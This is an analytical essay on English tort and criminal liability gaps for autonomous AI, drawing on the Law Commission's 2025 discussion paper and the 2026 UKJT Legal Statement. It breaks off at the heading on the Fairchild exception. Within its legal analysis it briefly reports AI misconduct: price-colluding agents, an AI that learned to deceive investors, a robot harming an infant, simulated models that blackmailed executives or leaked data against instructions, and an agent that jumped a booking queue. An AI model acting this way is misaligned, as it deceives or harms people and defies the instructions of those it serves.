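# Liability gaps from autonomous AI in the Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper

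## What the discussion paper is and what it calls a liability gap

A person who suffers injury or loss in England and Wales can claim compensation only from another person. That may be a human being (a natural person) or a body such as a company (a legal person), which can own property, owe duties and appear in court in its own name. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is neither. The Law Commission, an independent statutory body that keeps the law of England and Wales under review and recommends reforms, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* on 31 July 2025. One concern it raises is that increasingly autonomous AI could lead to "liability gaps", cases in which an AI system causes harm and no natural or legal person is liable.

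The discussion paper is a survey of about thirty pages, which the Commission calls "intentionally high-level". The Commission makes no proposals for reform in it, and aims instead to raise awareness and help identify where the law most needs reform. The paper covers liability for harm alongside crime, decisions by public authorities, copyright, data protection and bias. The Commission gives insurance as one reason for looking at these questions now. Where the law is uncertain, insurance can be hard to obtain and projects may never start. If harm happens without insurance, injured people may go without help or depend on public money. The Commission warns of a possible problem in the paper but does not find that the law fails.

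On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group under Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, issued its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The Legal Statement describes the law as it stands and, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, does not bind the courts. The Law Gazette reported that its drafters see "no conceptual reason" why the law of negligence cannot cover AI failures, though no court appears to have applied it to an AI failure yet. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* lists Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the discussion paper, as a member of the expert group the drafters consulted, so the Legal Statement is not wholly independent of the discussion paper.

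The Law Commission moved from discussion to provisional proposals on 8 October 2026, when it opened a consultation on reforming product liability (the 2026 consultation). According to its *Product liability* page, the aim is a regime fit for digital products and new technologies such as AI. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

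### Autonomy, adaptiveness and opacity

The discussion paper defines autonomy as the ability of an AI system to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. The Law Commission's example is AlphaGo, a program that chose its own moves in the board game Go against professional players, although a person had to place the stones. AI agents apply the same ability to everyday tasks with many steps. An agent told to arrange a holiday chooses the destination, searches for hotels and books one, perhaps after negotiating with the hotel's own agent. The Commission also describes a case in which the agents of two competing firms collude on price without either firm knowing.

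Adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so to change outputs over time. In older, rule-based programs, people wrote the rules, and the same input gave the same output. A machine learning system derives its behaviour from data. Later versions of AlphaGo, for example, started with only the rules of Go and trained by playing themselves. AlphaGo learned during training, but the definition of AI that the Commission takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development refers to adaptiveness after deployment. The difference matters for liability because a developer can test a system before selling it, but if the system keeps learning in the customer's house, the version that causes damage may not have been tested.

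Opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a system produced a particular output. It arises partly because companies keep technical details secret. *State v Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, concerned an offender who had been sentenced partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose method was a trade secret. Disclosure would not always solve the problem, because a modern model is a mathematical function so large that even its designers may be unable to find the reasons for an output in it. The Commission acknowledges that some commentators see a double standard here, since nobody explains human conduct by pointing to neurons either. That objection has less force in court, because counsel can cross-examine a human defendant about reasons, while a model's explanation of its own output is, as the Commission points out, not necessarily reliable.

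### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is the part of private law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. The claimant must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must also show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach (factual causation), and that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised that kind of harm as a risk (reasonable foreseeability). The defendant can respond that an unconnected event broke the chain of causation between the breach and the harm. Failure on any one of these points defeats the whole claim.

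Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Under Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act), a consumer can recover for personal injury and certain damage to property by proving that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A producer who took every reasonable care, and would therefore defeat a negligence claim, may still be liable under the 1987 Act.

An employer can also be vicariously liable, meaning liable without personal fault, for a wrong that an employee commits. This doctrine does not fit a business that hands work to an AI system, because the system is not a person. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* takes this point from the Legal Statement.

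### How the argument runs

It is settled law that an AI system has no legal personality, meaning that it cannot hold rights, owe duties, sue or be sued. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) observes that the Legal Statement has the same premise. The claimant must therefore find a person or company that is legally responsible for the harm. Usually there are several candidates: the company that developed the model, the supplier of its data, the software firm that built it into a product, the seller and the user. None of them is liable merely for being involved. Every cause of action (a legal ground for a claim) has conditions, and in negligence the claimant must satisfy all of them against the same defendant.

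Autonomy and adaptiveness make outputs harder to predict, so a defendant can argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable or that the unexpected output was an intervening cause. Opacity makes it hard to show that the harm would not have happened but for a particular decision in training, testing or use. Long supply chains obscure who owed the injured person a duty. If the claim against each possible defendant fails, even for different reasons, nobody is liable. For example, a healthcare provider very probably owes its patients a duty but may have used a diagnostic system properly, while the firm that prepared the data may have caused the error but owe the patient no duty.

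The same reasoning applies to rules that depend on a state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without any human check and has learned that false statements bring in more agreements. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The employees read none of the messages, so it may be difficult to show that the company knew the statements were false. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk and an unreasonable decision to take it, which may also be hard to prove if the risk looked remote after careful development and training. Prosecutors cannot charge the system, and it is possible that no one has committed an offence even though investors relied on false statements when they signed agreements.

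### What the Commission does not claim

The argument supports only the possibility of a liability gap. A claimant needs just one defendant who meets every condition for liability, so a gap opens only if all the potential defendants escape liability, which depends on the facts. The Law Commission accepts this, writing that autonomy and adaptiveness raise the possibility of gaps but do not "guarantee they will crystallise". It finds it difficult to assess where gaps may arise, but expects them more often with highly autonomous and adaptive systems than with those that are easier to predict and control.

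The discussion paper also does not regard liability gaps as unique to AI. Under present law, no one is liable for a good deal of harm. If a branch falls from a tree that its owner has inspected properly, the passer-by it injures bears the loss. Few lawyers would call this a gap, because negligence rests on the idea that people who take reasonable care should not have to pay. An AI accident with the same features is a liability gap on the literal definition, but meeting the definition does not show that the outcome is wrong.

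For the Commission, the crucial question is whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability. It does not set out those purposes in general terms. The closest it comes is a remark that one purpose of product liability is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce harm and insure against it. On that view, a household robot that injures a child despite thorough testing looks like a case for making the producer pay, whereas if the purpose of liability is to hold people to account for carelessness, the same case looks like an accident. The need for reform depends on which purpose is adopted at least as much as on anything technical about AI.

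### Three situations under one word

The word "gap" can cover three situations that call for different remedies, though this division is not the Commission's. In the first, no one is liable because everyone took reasonable care and no strict liability rule applies. In the second, liability depends on a duty, but it is unclear which firm in the supply chain, if any, owed one to the injured person. In the third, someone is legally liable but the claimant cannot prove it, because the evidence is a trade secret, the model's behaviour is hard to explain or the experts cost too much.

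When a claim fails only for lack of proof, someone was still liable, so strictly there is no liability gap. The Commission treats the cost and availability of evidence as practical rather than strictly legal issues. The injured person goes uncompensated either way, but the reform needed is different. If a rule is missing, the law needs a decision about who should bear the loss. If a duty is unclear, it needs a ruling or a statute, which may say that nobody owed one. Failures of proof need disclosure of evidence or a presumption in the claimant's favour.

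Later contributors have also used "gap" in more than one sense. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy KC, who led the drafting of the Legal Statement, described two suggested gaps at its launch. The first is harm that results even though deploying the AI was reasonable, and the second is the problem of proving causation. He called the causation gap more theoretical than real, since courts have found ways through hard cases before. Even if he is right about causation, that does not help someone injured by a carefully deployed system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, used the word more broadly still in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), to cover patchy legislation and the lack of any single body to co-ordinate regulators. It concluded that people would suffer harm from AI without getting redress.

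### Legal personality for AI systems

The argument starts from AI systems' lack of legal personality, so one answer would be to grant it to them. The Law Commission ends its paper with this option, which it calls perhaps radical and does not recommend, though Legal Futures put it in the headline of *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and obligations created by law, and it can differ between kinds of holder. Companies have it, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of it. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the question of a new category for robots. Experts called the idea ethically and legally inappropriate in an open letter, and it went no further.

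The Commission lists three arguments for giving AI systems legal personality. It could fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and might give AI systems themselves an incentive to develop safely in order to avoid being liable. The Commission also lists two arguments against it. Developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and it would be complex to let a system hold the funds and assets it would need to pay claims.

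The innovation benefit and the shield objection describe the same effect, since protecting developers takes that protection away from injured people. The problem of assets also weakens the claim that personality would fill liability gaps, because a judgment against a system with no money compensates nobody. The money would have to come from an owner or an insurer, and Parliament could make them pay directly without creating a new kind of person. The safety argument holds only if a system's behaviour would respond to the prospect of liability, and the Commission offers no evidence that it would. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), reject personality for AI and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons.

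Legislators who took up the option would have to decide which systems qualify. A spam filter probably would not. For more capable systems, theorists have suggested thresholds of autonomy, awareness and intentionality, but the Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough. If AI systems had owners with limited liability, as companies have shareholders, the Commission would expect something like company registration, with named controllers and annual accounts.

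Legal personality would provide a defendant but would not settle whether that defendant had done anything wrong. If an AI system owed a duty of care, a court would need a standard for judging its conduct. The obvious comparison is with a reasonable human professional, but a system may be much better than a professional at one part of a task and worse at another. The Commission leaves open whether this comparison would be appropriate.

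## Foreseeability and fault when an AI system acts unpredictably

The Law Commission's main example in private law is a household robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without human direction. Its makers followed every applicable standard and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. It never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. A consumer buys one, and it injures an infant while cleaning the home. Nobody knows why, but the system may have classed the infant as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

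The makers could argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, or that the system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause. The Commission applies only the foreseeability argument to the robot, and doubts that it would work. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact way the harm happens does not have to be foreseeable. A machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby, for whatever reason.

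Foreseeable harm is not enough for the family to succeed in negligence. They must also prove a breach of duty, and defendants who took all reasonable precautions have not committed one. The family may have a separate claim under the 1987 Act, because its strict liability covers AI built into physical products such as robots (Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026).

### What foreseeability decides

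English courts use foreseeability at several points in a negligence claim, for different purposes. The discussion paper covers it under causation but does not discuss the leading cases, which show why the Commission's answer is right and where it might fail.

At the duty stage, the court considers whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that carelessness might injure someone in the claimant's position. This is easy to show when a manufacturer's product injures a child in the buyer's home, but harder when the defendant is a firm further back in the supply chain.

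Foreseeability matters again at the end of the claim, when the court considers remoteness of damage. A careless defendant is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The Privy Council laid down this rule in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* in 1961, after oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour, caught fire and damaged a wharf. According to the judgment on BAILII, the trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council therefore held that they were not liable for the fire, although they had been careless in spilling the oil.

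In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 Scottish appeal, the House of Lords decided how closely an accident must match what was foreseeable. Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion threw him in and burned him badly. The Post Office was liable even though burns from a lamp were foreseeable and the explosion was not. Lord Reid called the lamp a "known source of danger" and held that the unforeseeable way it caused the accident was no defence.

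A robot is a known source of danger to an infant in much the same sense. However, Lord Reid accepted in the judgment on BAILII that if nobody can prove what caused an accident, the cause may have been something new and unforeseeable, such as a falling ceiling. Nobody knows why the robot acted as it did, so its makers might rely on this passage. But both of the Commission's explanations are part of the robot's ordinary operation, so they are more like the lamp than the ceiling. The family would still have to connect the injury to some particular carelessness, which may be difficult if the system is opaque.

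The makers could also try to define the kind of harm narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided after *Hughes*, a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of very hot liquid, which erupted and burned a man standing nearby. According to the judgment on BAILII, nobody had thought it unsafe for such a cover to go into the bath. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, although a burn from an ordinary splash would have been foreseeable. A robot that strikes or crushes a child causes a foreseeable kind of injury on almost any description. If the robot mixed two cleaning products and filled the kitchen with poisonous gas, the makers would have a stronger argument.

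### Small risks and reasonable precautions

A reasonable person may foresee a risk and still do nothing about it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck Miss Stone outside her home, just under 100 yards from the batsman. The top of the fence stood 17 feet above the pitch. According to a summary of the case, a neighbour testified that balls had reached his house or yard five or six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club could foresee such an accident but was not negligent, because the risk was so small.

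*The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966, limits how far defendants can rely on the cricket case. It arose from the same harbour fire, but the claimants were shipowners and the evidence was different. This time the judges concluded that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. A reasonable person does not ignore such a risk when removing it is easy and cheap, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so the defendants were liable.

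Courts still reason in this way. A judge awarded £16,911.84 to a woman injured by a cricket ball while walking in a London park, according to the appeal judgment published by The National Archives. The High Court reversed the decision in *Lewis v Wandsworth* in 2020. According to Goudie (2020) in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, it did so because a foreseeable accident is not enough, and the court must also consider how serious the accident might be, how likely it was and what measures could have prevented it.

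For the robot, the argument would therefore be about what else the makers could have done, such as adding a setting that stops the machine when a small child is in the room or warning buyers not to leave it alone with a baby. If a precaution like that was cheap and effective, the low probability of injury would not excuse the makers for leaving it out. Compliance with industry standards would help the makers but would not be conclusive.

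Unpredictability matters more here than at the remoteness stage. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes two difficulties raised in the January 2026 draft of the Legal Statement. It may be hard to judge whether programmers took reasonable care when software has developed through processes that are opaque even to them. An AI system may also achieve its objective in a way that a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict. *Hughes* does not solve this problem, because people cannot be blamed for not guarding against a failure they had no reason to imagine. But some precautions work even if nobody has imagined the particular failure. A limit on the force of the robot's arm, for example, protects a child whether the system has mistaken the child for rubbish or for something else.

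### Are unexpected outcomes expected?

If a small risk is enough for foreseeability and the mechanism of harm is irrelevant, every harm from an unpredictable AI system may be foreseeable. The Law Commission raises this as a potential problem, which it summarises as "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected." Whether that is true depends partly on whether one considers a single robot or all robots.

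Suppose, for illustration, that household robots cause one injury per 100 million operating hours, and that a million of them each run for 500 hours a year. Over those 500 million hours, the manufacturer should expect about five injuries. If the injuries are independent, the chance of a year without any is below 1 per cent. Yet the annual risk from any one robot is only 1 in 200,000, and nobody can predict which homes the injuries will happen in.

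On the same figures, a clean test record is limited evidence of safety. Ten million hours of testing would produce no injuries about nine times out of ten. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no worse than one in 100 million hours, the manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without an injury, equivalent to running more than 34,000 robots day and night for a year.

A manufacturer that chooses one design for a million homes could hardly call five injuries a year unforeseeable, though a parent who switches on a single robot might. Foreseeing the injuries does not by itself establish breach, since manufacturers also know that ladders and kitchen knives will injure some customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a £20 sensor would prevent all the injuries and that each robot lasts ten years. Fitting the sensor to every robot would cost £20 million and prevent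 about 50 injuries, or £400,000 for each injury avoided. English judges compare the burden of a precaution with the risk it would remove, though they do not decide breach by a formula.

The Commission's phrase is less convincing if it means that every kind of harm is foreseeable. A person can expect an AI system to do something surprising without foreseeing burns, financial loss or a leak of medical records. If a general expectation of surprises were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit liability for AI, which is hard to reconcile with *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*.

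### The robot's output as an intervening cause

The discussion paper relies on a chapter by Sandy Steel (misspelled "Steele" in the endnotes) to show that careful defendants escape liability and to raise the question of whether all AI harms are foreseeable. Steel is Professor of Law and Philosophy of Law at Oxford and, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Sandy Steel appointed as an Adviser*, advises an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI. In *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), he identifies two core problems for the rules of causation in private law: opacity, which makes causation hard to prove, and autonomy. He points out that if an AI system can be an intervening agent, using one would help people avoid liability. He also considers whether AI justifies departing from the ordinary principles in some contexts.

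Steel's warning about avoiding liability is a strong reason for courts to reject the intervening cause argument. If they accepted it, a business could improve its legal position by giving a dangerous job to a machine instead of an employee. According to HSF Kramer, the draft Legal Statement accepted that a system learning new behaviour could in theory break the chain of causation, as an extreme natural event sometimes does. The draft added that courts would be slow to reach that conclusion, because policy favours finding a legal person liable.

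Freshfields reports that the final version compares AI developers with a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The victim can at least sue the criminal, but someone harmed by a robot cannot sue the robot.

The argument is also weak because courts are reluctant to treat an event as an intervening cause when the defendant had a duty to guard against it. The makers need the argument only if they were careless in selling a robot that could mistake a baby for rubbish, and in that case they can hardly rely on the mistake to escape liability.

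### Careful doctors and hidden bias

The Law Commission describes a second way a gap could open, which does not require the system to behave strangely. In this example, a doctor uses AI to analyse medical images, and the system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. There is evidence that AI outperforms people on some diagnostic tests, so a doctor might be in breach for overruling the system. But the patient is harmed because the training data contain a bias that the developer did not find despite full testing, even though everyone seems to have acted reasonably.

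A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Legal Statement's view that a professional, such as a doctor, may be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it, and also for failing to test or oversee its outputs. HSF Kramer adds that, according to the draft, courts may sometimes accept that a professional can reasonably carry out only limited checks, and at other times decide that the professional should not have used AI at all. The patient's claim against the doctor could depend on which view the court takes.

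It is harder to believe that a developer is without fault when its system is biased, because bias is a well-known risk. The Commission describes an American algorithm that used past healthcare spending to measure medical need, and so identified too few very sick Black patients as needing extra care. After examples like that, a developer that has not compared error rates between groups of patients would struggle to call its testing complete. The liability gap remains for biases that reasonable testing would miss, perhaps because the test data included too few patients from a particular group.

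A hospital's own duties may not fill the liability gap. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT considers that an NHS Trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if the Trust took all reasonable steps. This is because some duties are non-delegable, so a body cannot escape them by giving the work to someone else. But *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that such a duty makes the hospital liable for its contractor's negligence. If the developer was also careful, there may be no negligence for which the hospital is liable.

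### False statements and the company's state of mind

Ignorance protects a defendant more when liability depends on what the defendant actually knew. In the Law Commission's example of false statements to investors, the company might therefore escape conviction because it neither knew the statements were false nor was reckless about them. Prosecutors generally also need to identify a person whose conduct and state of mind the law attributes to the company. The civil wrong of deceit raises a similar problem. A&O Shearman explains that nobody needs to have read each message, but people must have been sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment. A company that kept using the system after complaints about false statements would be easier to pursue than one that had no warning.

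### How far the Legal Statement disagrees

The UKJT is more confident than the Law Commission about existing law. In a passage quoted by Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*, it finds that in many cases applying negligence to AI failures raises no "practical difficulty", let alone a conceptual one. In August 2026 its chair, Vos (2026), said in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that app developers may well be liable if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care to control answers on subjects such as self-harm. That case is easier than the robot case because both the danger and the missing precaution are obvious.

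The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This goes slightly further than the quoted words, which make the level of autonomy one factor, along with the system's capabilities and limitations and the supervision it had or should have had. A&O Shearman reports a concession that courts may struggle to impose liability on providers of more autonomous systems without developing the law of tort. Greater autonomy leaves fewer people between the developer and the harm, but it can make a particular failure harder to anticipate.

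The phrase "highly likely" does not remove the need to prove breach either. Freshfields quotes the UKJT's view that, in the absence of fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". On that view, the robot's makers are not liable in negligence if they were careful, and the Commission reaches the same conclusion. The Law Gazette reported Matthew Lavy KC's observation at the launch that in the real world someone has decided to deploy the AI. The family could sue whoever made that decision, but they would still have to show that it was careless.

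### Whether recent incidents make more harm foreseeable

Courts judge defendants by what they should have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital was not negligent for using anaesthetic that had become contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers, because the danger was unknown when the operations took place. Once such a danger is public, a hospital that ignores it is much more likely to be found negligent.

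Reports of AI misbehaviour could have the same effect, although this is an inference from the general law and no English court has decided the point. The Law Commission describes tests, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, in which 16 advanced models worked in a simulated business. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to fictional competitors, even when expressly told not to. In his August 2026 speech, Vos mentioned a newspaper report from Australia about an AI agent that had improperly moved its user up the queue for gym classes. A business that now gives an agent access to its email and confidential files would find it harder to argue that a leak was unforeseeable. It would also have to explain why it did not restrict that access or require a person to approve messages.

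The inference is limited to similar kinds of harm. Blackmail in a simulated office is little evidence of whether a cleaning robot will injure a child. The family does not need that evidence, because the danger of a moving machine near an infant was already obvious. A report published after the robot was sold would not show that the original design was careless, though it might show that the makers should have warned owners or changed the software.

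## Who in the supply chain owes the injured person a duty

A claimant in negligence must show that the careless party owed them a duty of care, as well as showing carelessness and a foreseeable injury. With AI, there may be many parties to consider. The Law Commission divides the making and use of an AI system into seven steps: collecting and preparing data, training a model, designing the software or product around it, fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task), testing the result, putting it into use and monitoring it afterwards. One company may carry out several steps, or each step may be carried out by a different company, and the companies may be in different countries. Some steps repeat, such as when a developer retrains a system on new data.

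The Commission gives the example of a medical diagnostics system that a healthcare provider hires a contractor to develop. The contractor obtains access to a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) and fine-tunes it for one diagnostic task. The provider compiles the extra data with help from a specialist data firm, and a software firm writes the program that surrounds the model. After testing, the provider's staff use the system with patients. Suppose it then misses a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts too late.

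### Remote producers

When courts decide whether a duty exists, they consider, among other factors, how close the defendant is to the victim (proximity) and whether the defendant could have prevented the harm. The provider deals directly with the patient and can stop using the tool at any time, but it may have had little control over the design. The data firm may have shaped the system a great deal, but it is far removed from the patient. Their roles overlap more than the Commission suggests, because in its own example the provider helped to compile the data. If the provider's old records contained wrong diagnoses, its own carelessness may have caused the error.

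The Commission itself counters that English law dealt with remote producers long before AI. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. The Commission calls her the purchaser, but a friend had bought the drink, so she could not sue the café for breach of contract. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty to the final consumer of its product. Lord Atkin based this on the "neighbour principle", under which people must take reasonable care not to injure those they ought to have in mind as closely affected by their actions.

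Lord Atkin also limited the duty to goods that reach the consumer as they left the factory, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination", such as ginger beer in a sealed, dark bottle. A foundation model, by contrast, goes through fine-tuning and testing, and a doctor may review each result. At each of these stages, companies earlier in the supply chain can argue that somebody else should have caught the error. The strength of that argument depends on whether that person had a realistic chance of catching it.

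### The Legal Statement's view of each company

According to A&O Shearman's report on the Legal Statement, a radiologist owes the patient a duty whether or not AI helps with the scan. The harder cases are further up the chain. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the contractor (an "application developer" in the Legal Statement) may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that its output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect and that they would cause harm. This fits Lord Atkin's limit, since a doctor's review doesn't protect patients from mistakes that doctors cannot see. The Legal Statement cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast implant manufacturer liable for failing to warn surgeons properly that the implant could rupture.

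A&O Shearman notes the UKJT's view that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has previously sent out updates after the sale to deal with risks. A&O Shearman doubts that this would discourage updates, though it seems to penalise developers for sending them. The firm reasons that a developer that stopped sending updates would make an accident more likely and might be in breach if a court found a duty anyway.

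*Perrett v Collins* (1998) is a useful guide to whether the data firm and the software firm owe a duty. The Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed, even though the inspector had neither built nor flown it. A firm that labels scans for a cancer detection tool knows equally well that a mistake could hurt someone. But it could argue that the contractor tests the system after the labelling is finished, whereas the inspector's approval was one of the last checks before take-off. A software firm whose program attached results to the wrong patients would have a weaker argument about later checks, because a doctor who saw a plausible result would have no reason to doubt whose it was.

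The foundation model developer is in the strongest position to avoid liability. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the UKJT finds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A&O Shearman explains that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show that a particular one was foreseeable. But Mandagere reports that a developer may owe a duty when foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm, and developers that market their models to hospitals could hardly claim that medical use was unforeseeable. They could still argue that they relied on the contractor to test the finished tool.

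Mandagere compares this with *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case that was ongoing in July 2026. The claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI owed a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT directly to the user, so the case would be of little help in deciding whether a developer owes a duty to patients when its model reaches them only through a contractor and a hospital.

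A developer might also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" that someone else misused. The UKJT considers this "not impossible" but rare, and expects that more general systems would require more extreme facts. A&O Shearman questions the UKJT's comparison with knife manufacturers, since misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than misuse of a knife. It also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a company involved in selling a ship for scrap owed a duty over dangerous working conditions in a Bangladeshi shipbreaking yard. This argument would not help the patient with the missed tumour, because nobody misused the tool.

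### When the hospital answers for someone else's mistake

If a hospital's radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, the hospital is vicariously liable as the employer, but it is not vicariously liable if an AI system makes the same mistake without a radiologist. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes, vicarious liability can still arise when a person negligently misuses AI, so the hospital would be liable if an employee did so.

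Non-delegable duties, which can make an NHS trust liable for a faulty diagnostic tool, solve part of this problem. Mills & Reeve point out that the consultation draft did not discuss them. According to Mandagere, the UKJT holds the trust liable because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has agreed to provide. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that such duties are rare and trace their modern definition to *Woodland v Essex* (2013). In that case, the Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for the negligence of contractors who ran a school swimming lesson in which a pupil was seriously injured.

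The trust could argue from *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which a metal tool splintered and injured a worker's eye. An employer's duty to provide safe equipment is non-delegable, but the House of Lords held that the employer, who had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness. Parliament reversed that result in 1969, but only for employees. The trust might say that it bought the AI system as equipment and did not hand over any of its work. The patient would answer that a system which reads scans does part of the diagnosis, as an outside radiologist would. The patient probably has the better argument when the system works alone, and a weaker one when it only highlights areas for a doctor to examine.

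### What contracts can and cannot settle

Freshfields report the UKJT's view that contracts will generally be the main way of dividing liability within the supply chain. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a foundation model developer that excludes liability for a customer's use of its model and makes the customer responsible instead. These terms decide which company bears the cost. An NHS patient has no contract with any of the companies or with the hospital. A business also cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

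A contract can leave a company paying for a mistake it did not make. A&O Shearman describes application developers as part of a "squeezed middle". They may be unable to pass all their liability on to customers, while the foundation model developer refuses to accept any of it.

A trust that has compensated a patient may want the developer to pay a share. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows the trust to claim against anyone else liable for the same damage, though Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that a contract can limit or prevent such a claim. The other party must also be someone the patient could have sued successfully. If a court decides that a foundation model developer owed the patient no duty, the trust cannot obtain a contribution from it under the Act. The trust would have to rely on a promise in a contract, and it may have no contract with that developer.

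### Several suspects and no defendant

Even if every company owed the patient a duty, the patient would have to prove which of them caused the injury. In a hypothetical case, the hospital used the system properly and has no non-delegable duty, and exactly one careless company caused the error. On the evidence, there is a 40 per cent probability that it was the contractor, 35 per cent that it was the foundation model developer and 25 per cent that it was the data firm. The patient would lose against all three, even though one of them is certainly to blame, because none of the probabilities is above 50 per cent.

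A little more evidence can change the result. If an expert clears the data firm and the other two probabilities keep the same ratio, the contractor's probability rises to 40 out of 75, or about 53 per cent. The contractor then has to pay full damages, and the foundation model developer pays nothing.

If the hospital has a non-delegable duty that covers the work of all three companies, the patient may not need to identify which one was careless, because the hospital would be liable whichever it was. It is easiest to argue that the duty covers the work of the contractor, which the hospital chose, and hardest to argue that it covers the work of the foundation model developer, which the hospital may never have dealt with.

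The Legal Statement discusses two ways in which English courts have relaxed the ordinary test of factual causation. Neither would help the patient in this example, because both require the defendant to have been careless, and two of the three companies were not. They could help only if more than one company was at fault.

#### Material contribution to damage

The first principle applies when several breaches of duty combine to produce one injury. According to Mishcon de Reya, each party's breach must have contributed to the harm without being necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then has to prove only that the defendant's breach made a material (more than trivial) contribution. Courts already use this principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI.

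Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using AI, that negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution above a threshold. If neither release alone would have crossed the threshold, the ordinary test seems to be enough, because removing either would have prevented the harm. The principle is needed when there are more contributors.

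For example, suppose the diagnostic system flags a scan for review if it scores at least 70 out of 100. The patient's scan should have scored 85, but careless mistakes by the contractor, the data firm and the software firm each took off 10 points, so it scored 55. Correcting any one mistake would have raised the score only to 65, so the system would still have missed the tumour. Each company could say that its mistake made no difference. Under the material contribution principle, all three could be liable. Each would normally be liable for the whole of an injury that cannot be divided, so the patient could recover full compensation from one company, which could then pursue the others.

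Mandagere states that the principle applies only where there are multiple wrongdoers, but the original case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), was wider than that. A worker developed a lung disease from silica dust, and the House of Lords held his employer liable even though the employer was at fault for only part of the dust. A patient whose tumour was already difficult to see might rely on *Bonnington* if carelessly prepared data made the system less likely to find it, but would need evidence that the data contributed to the missed diagnosis.

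#### The *Fairchild* exception

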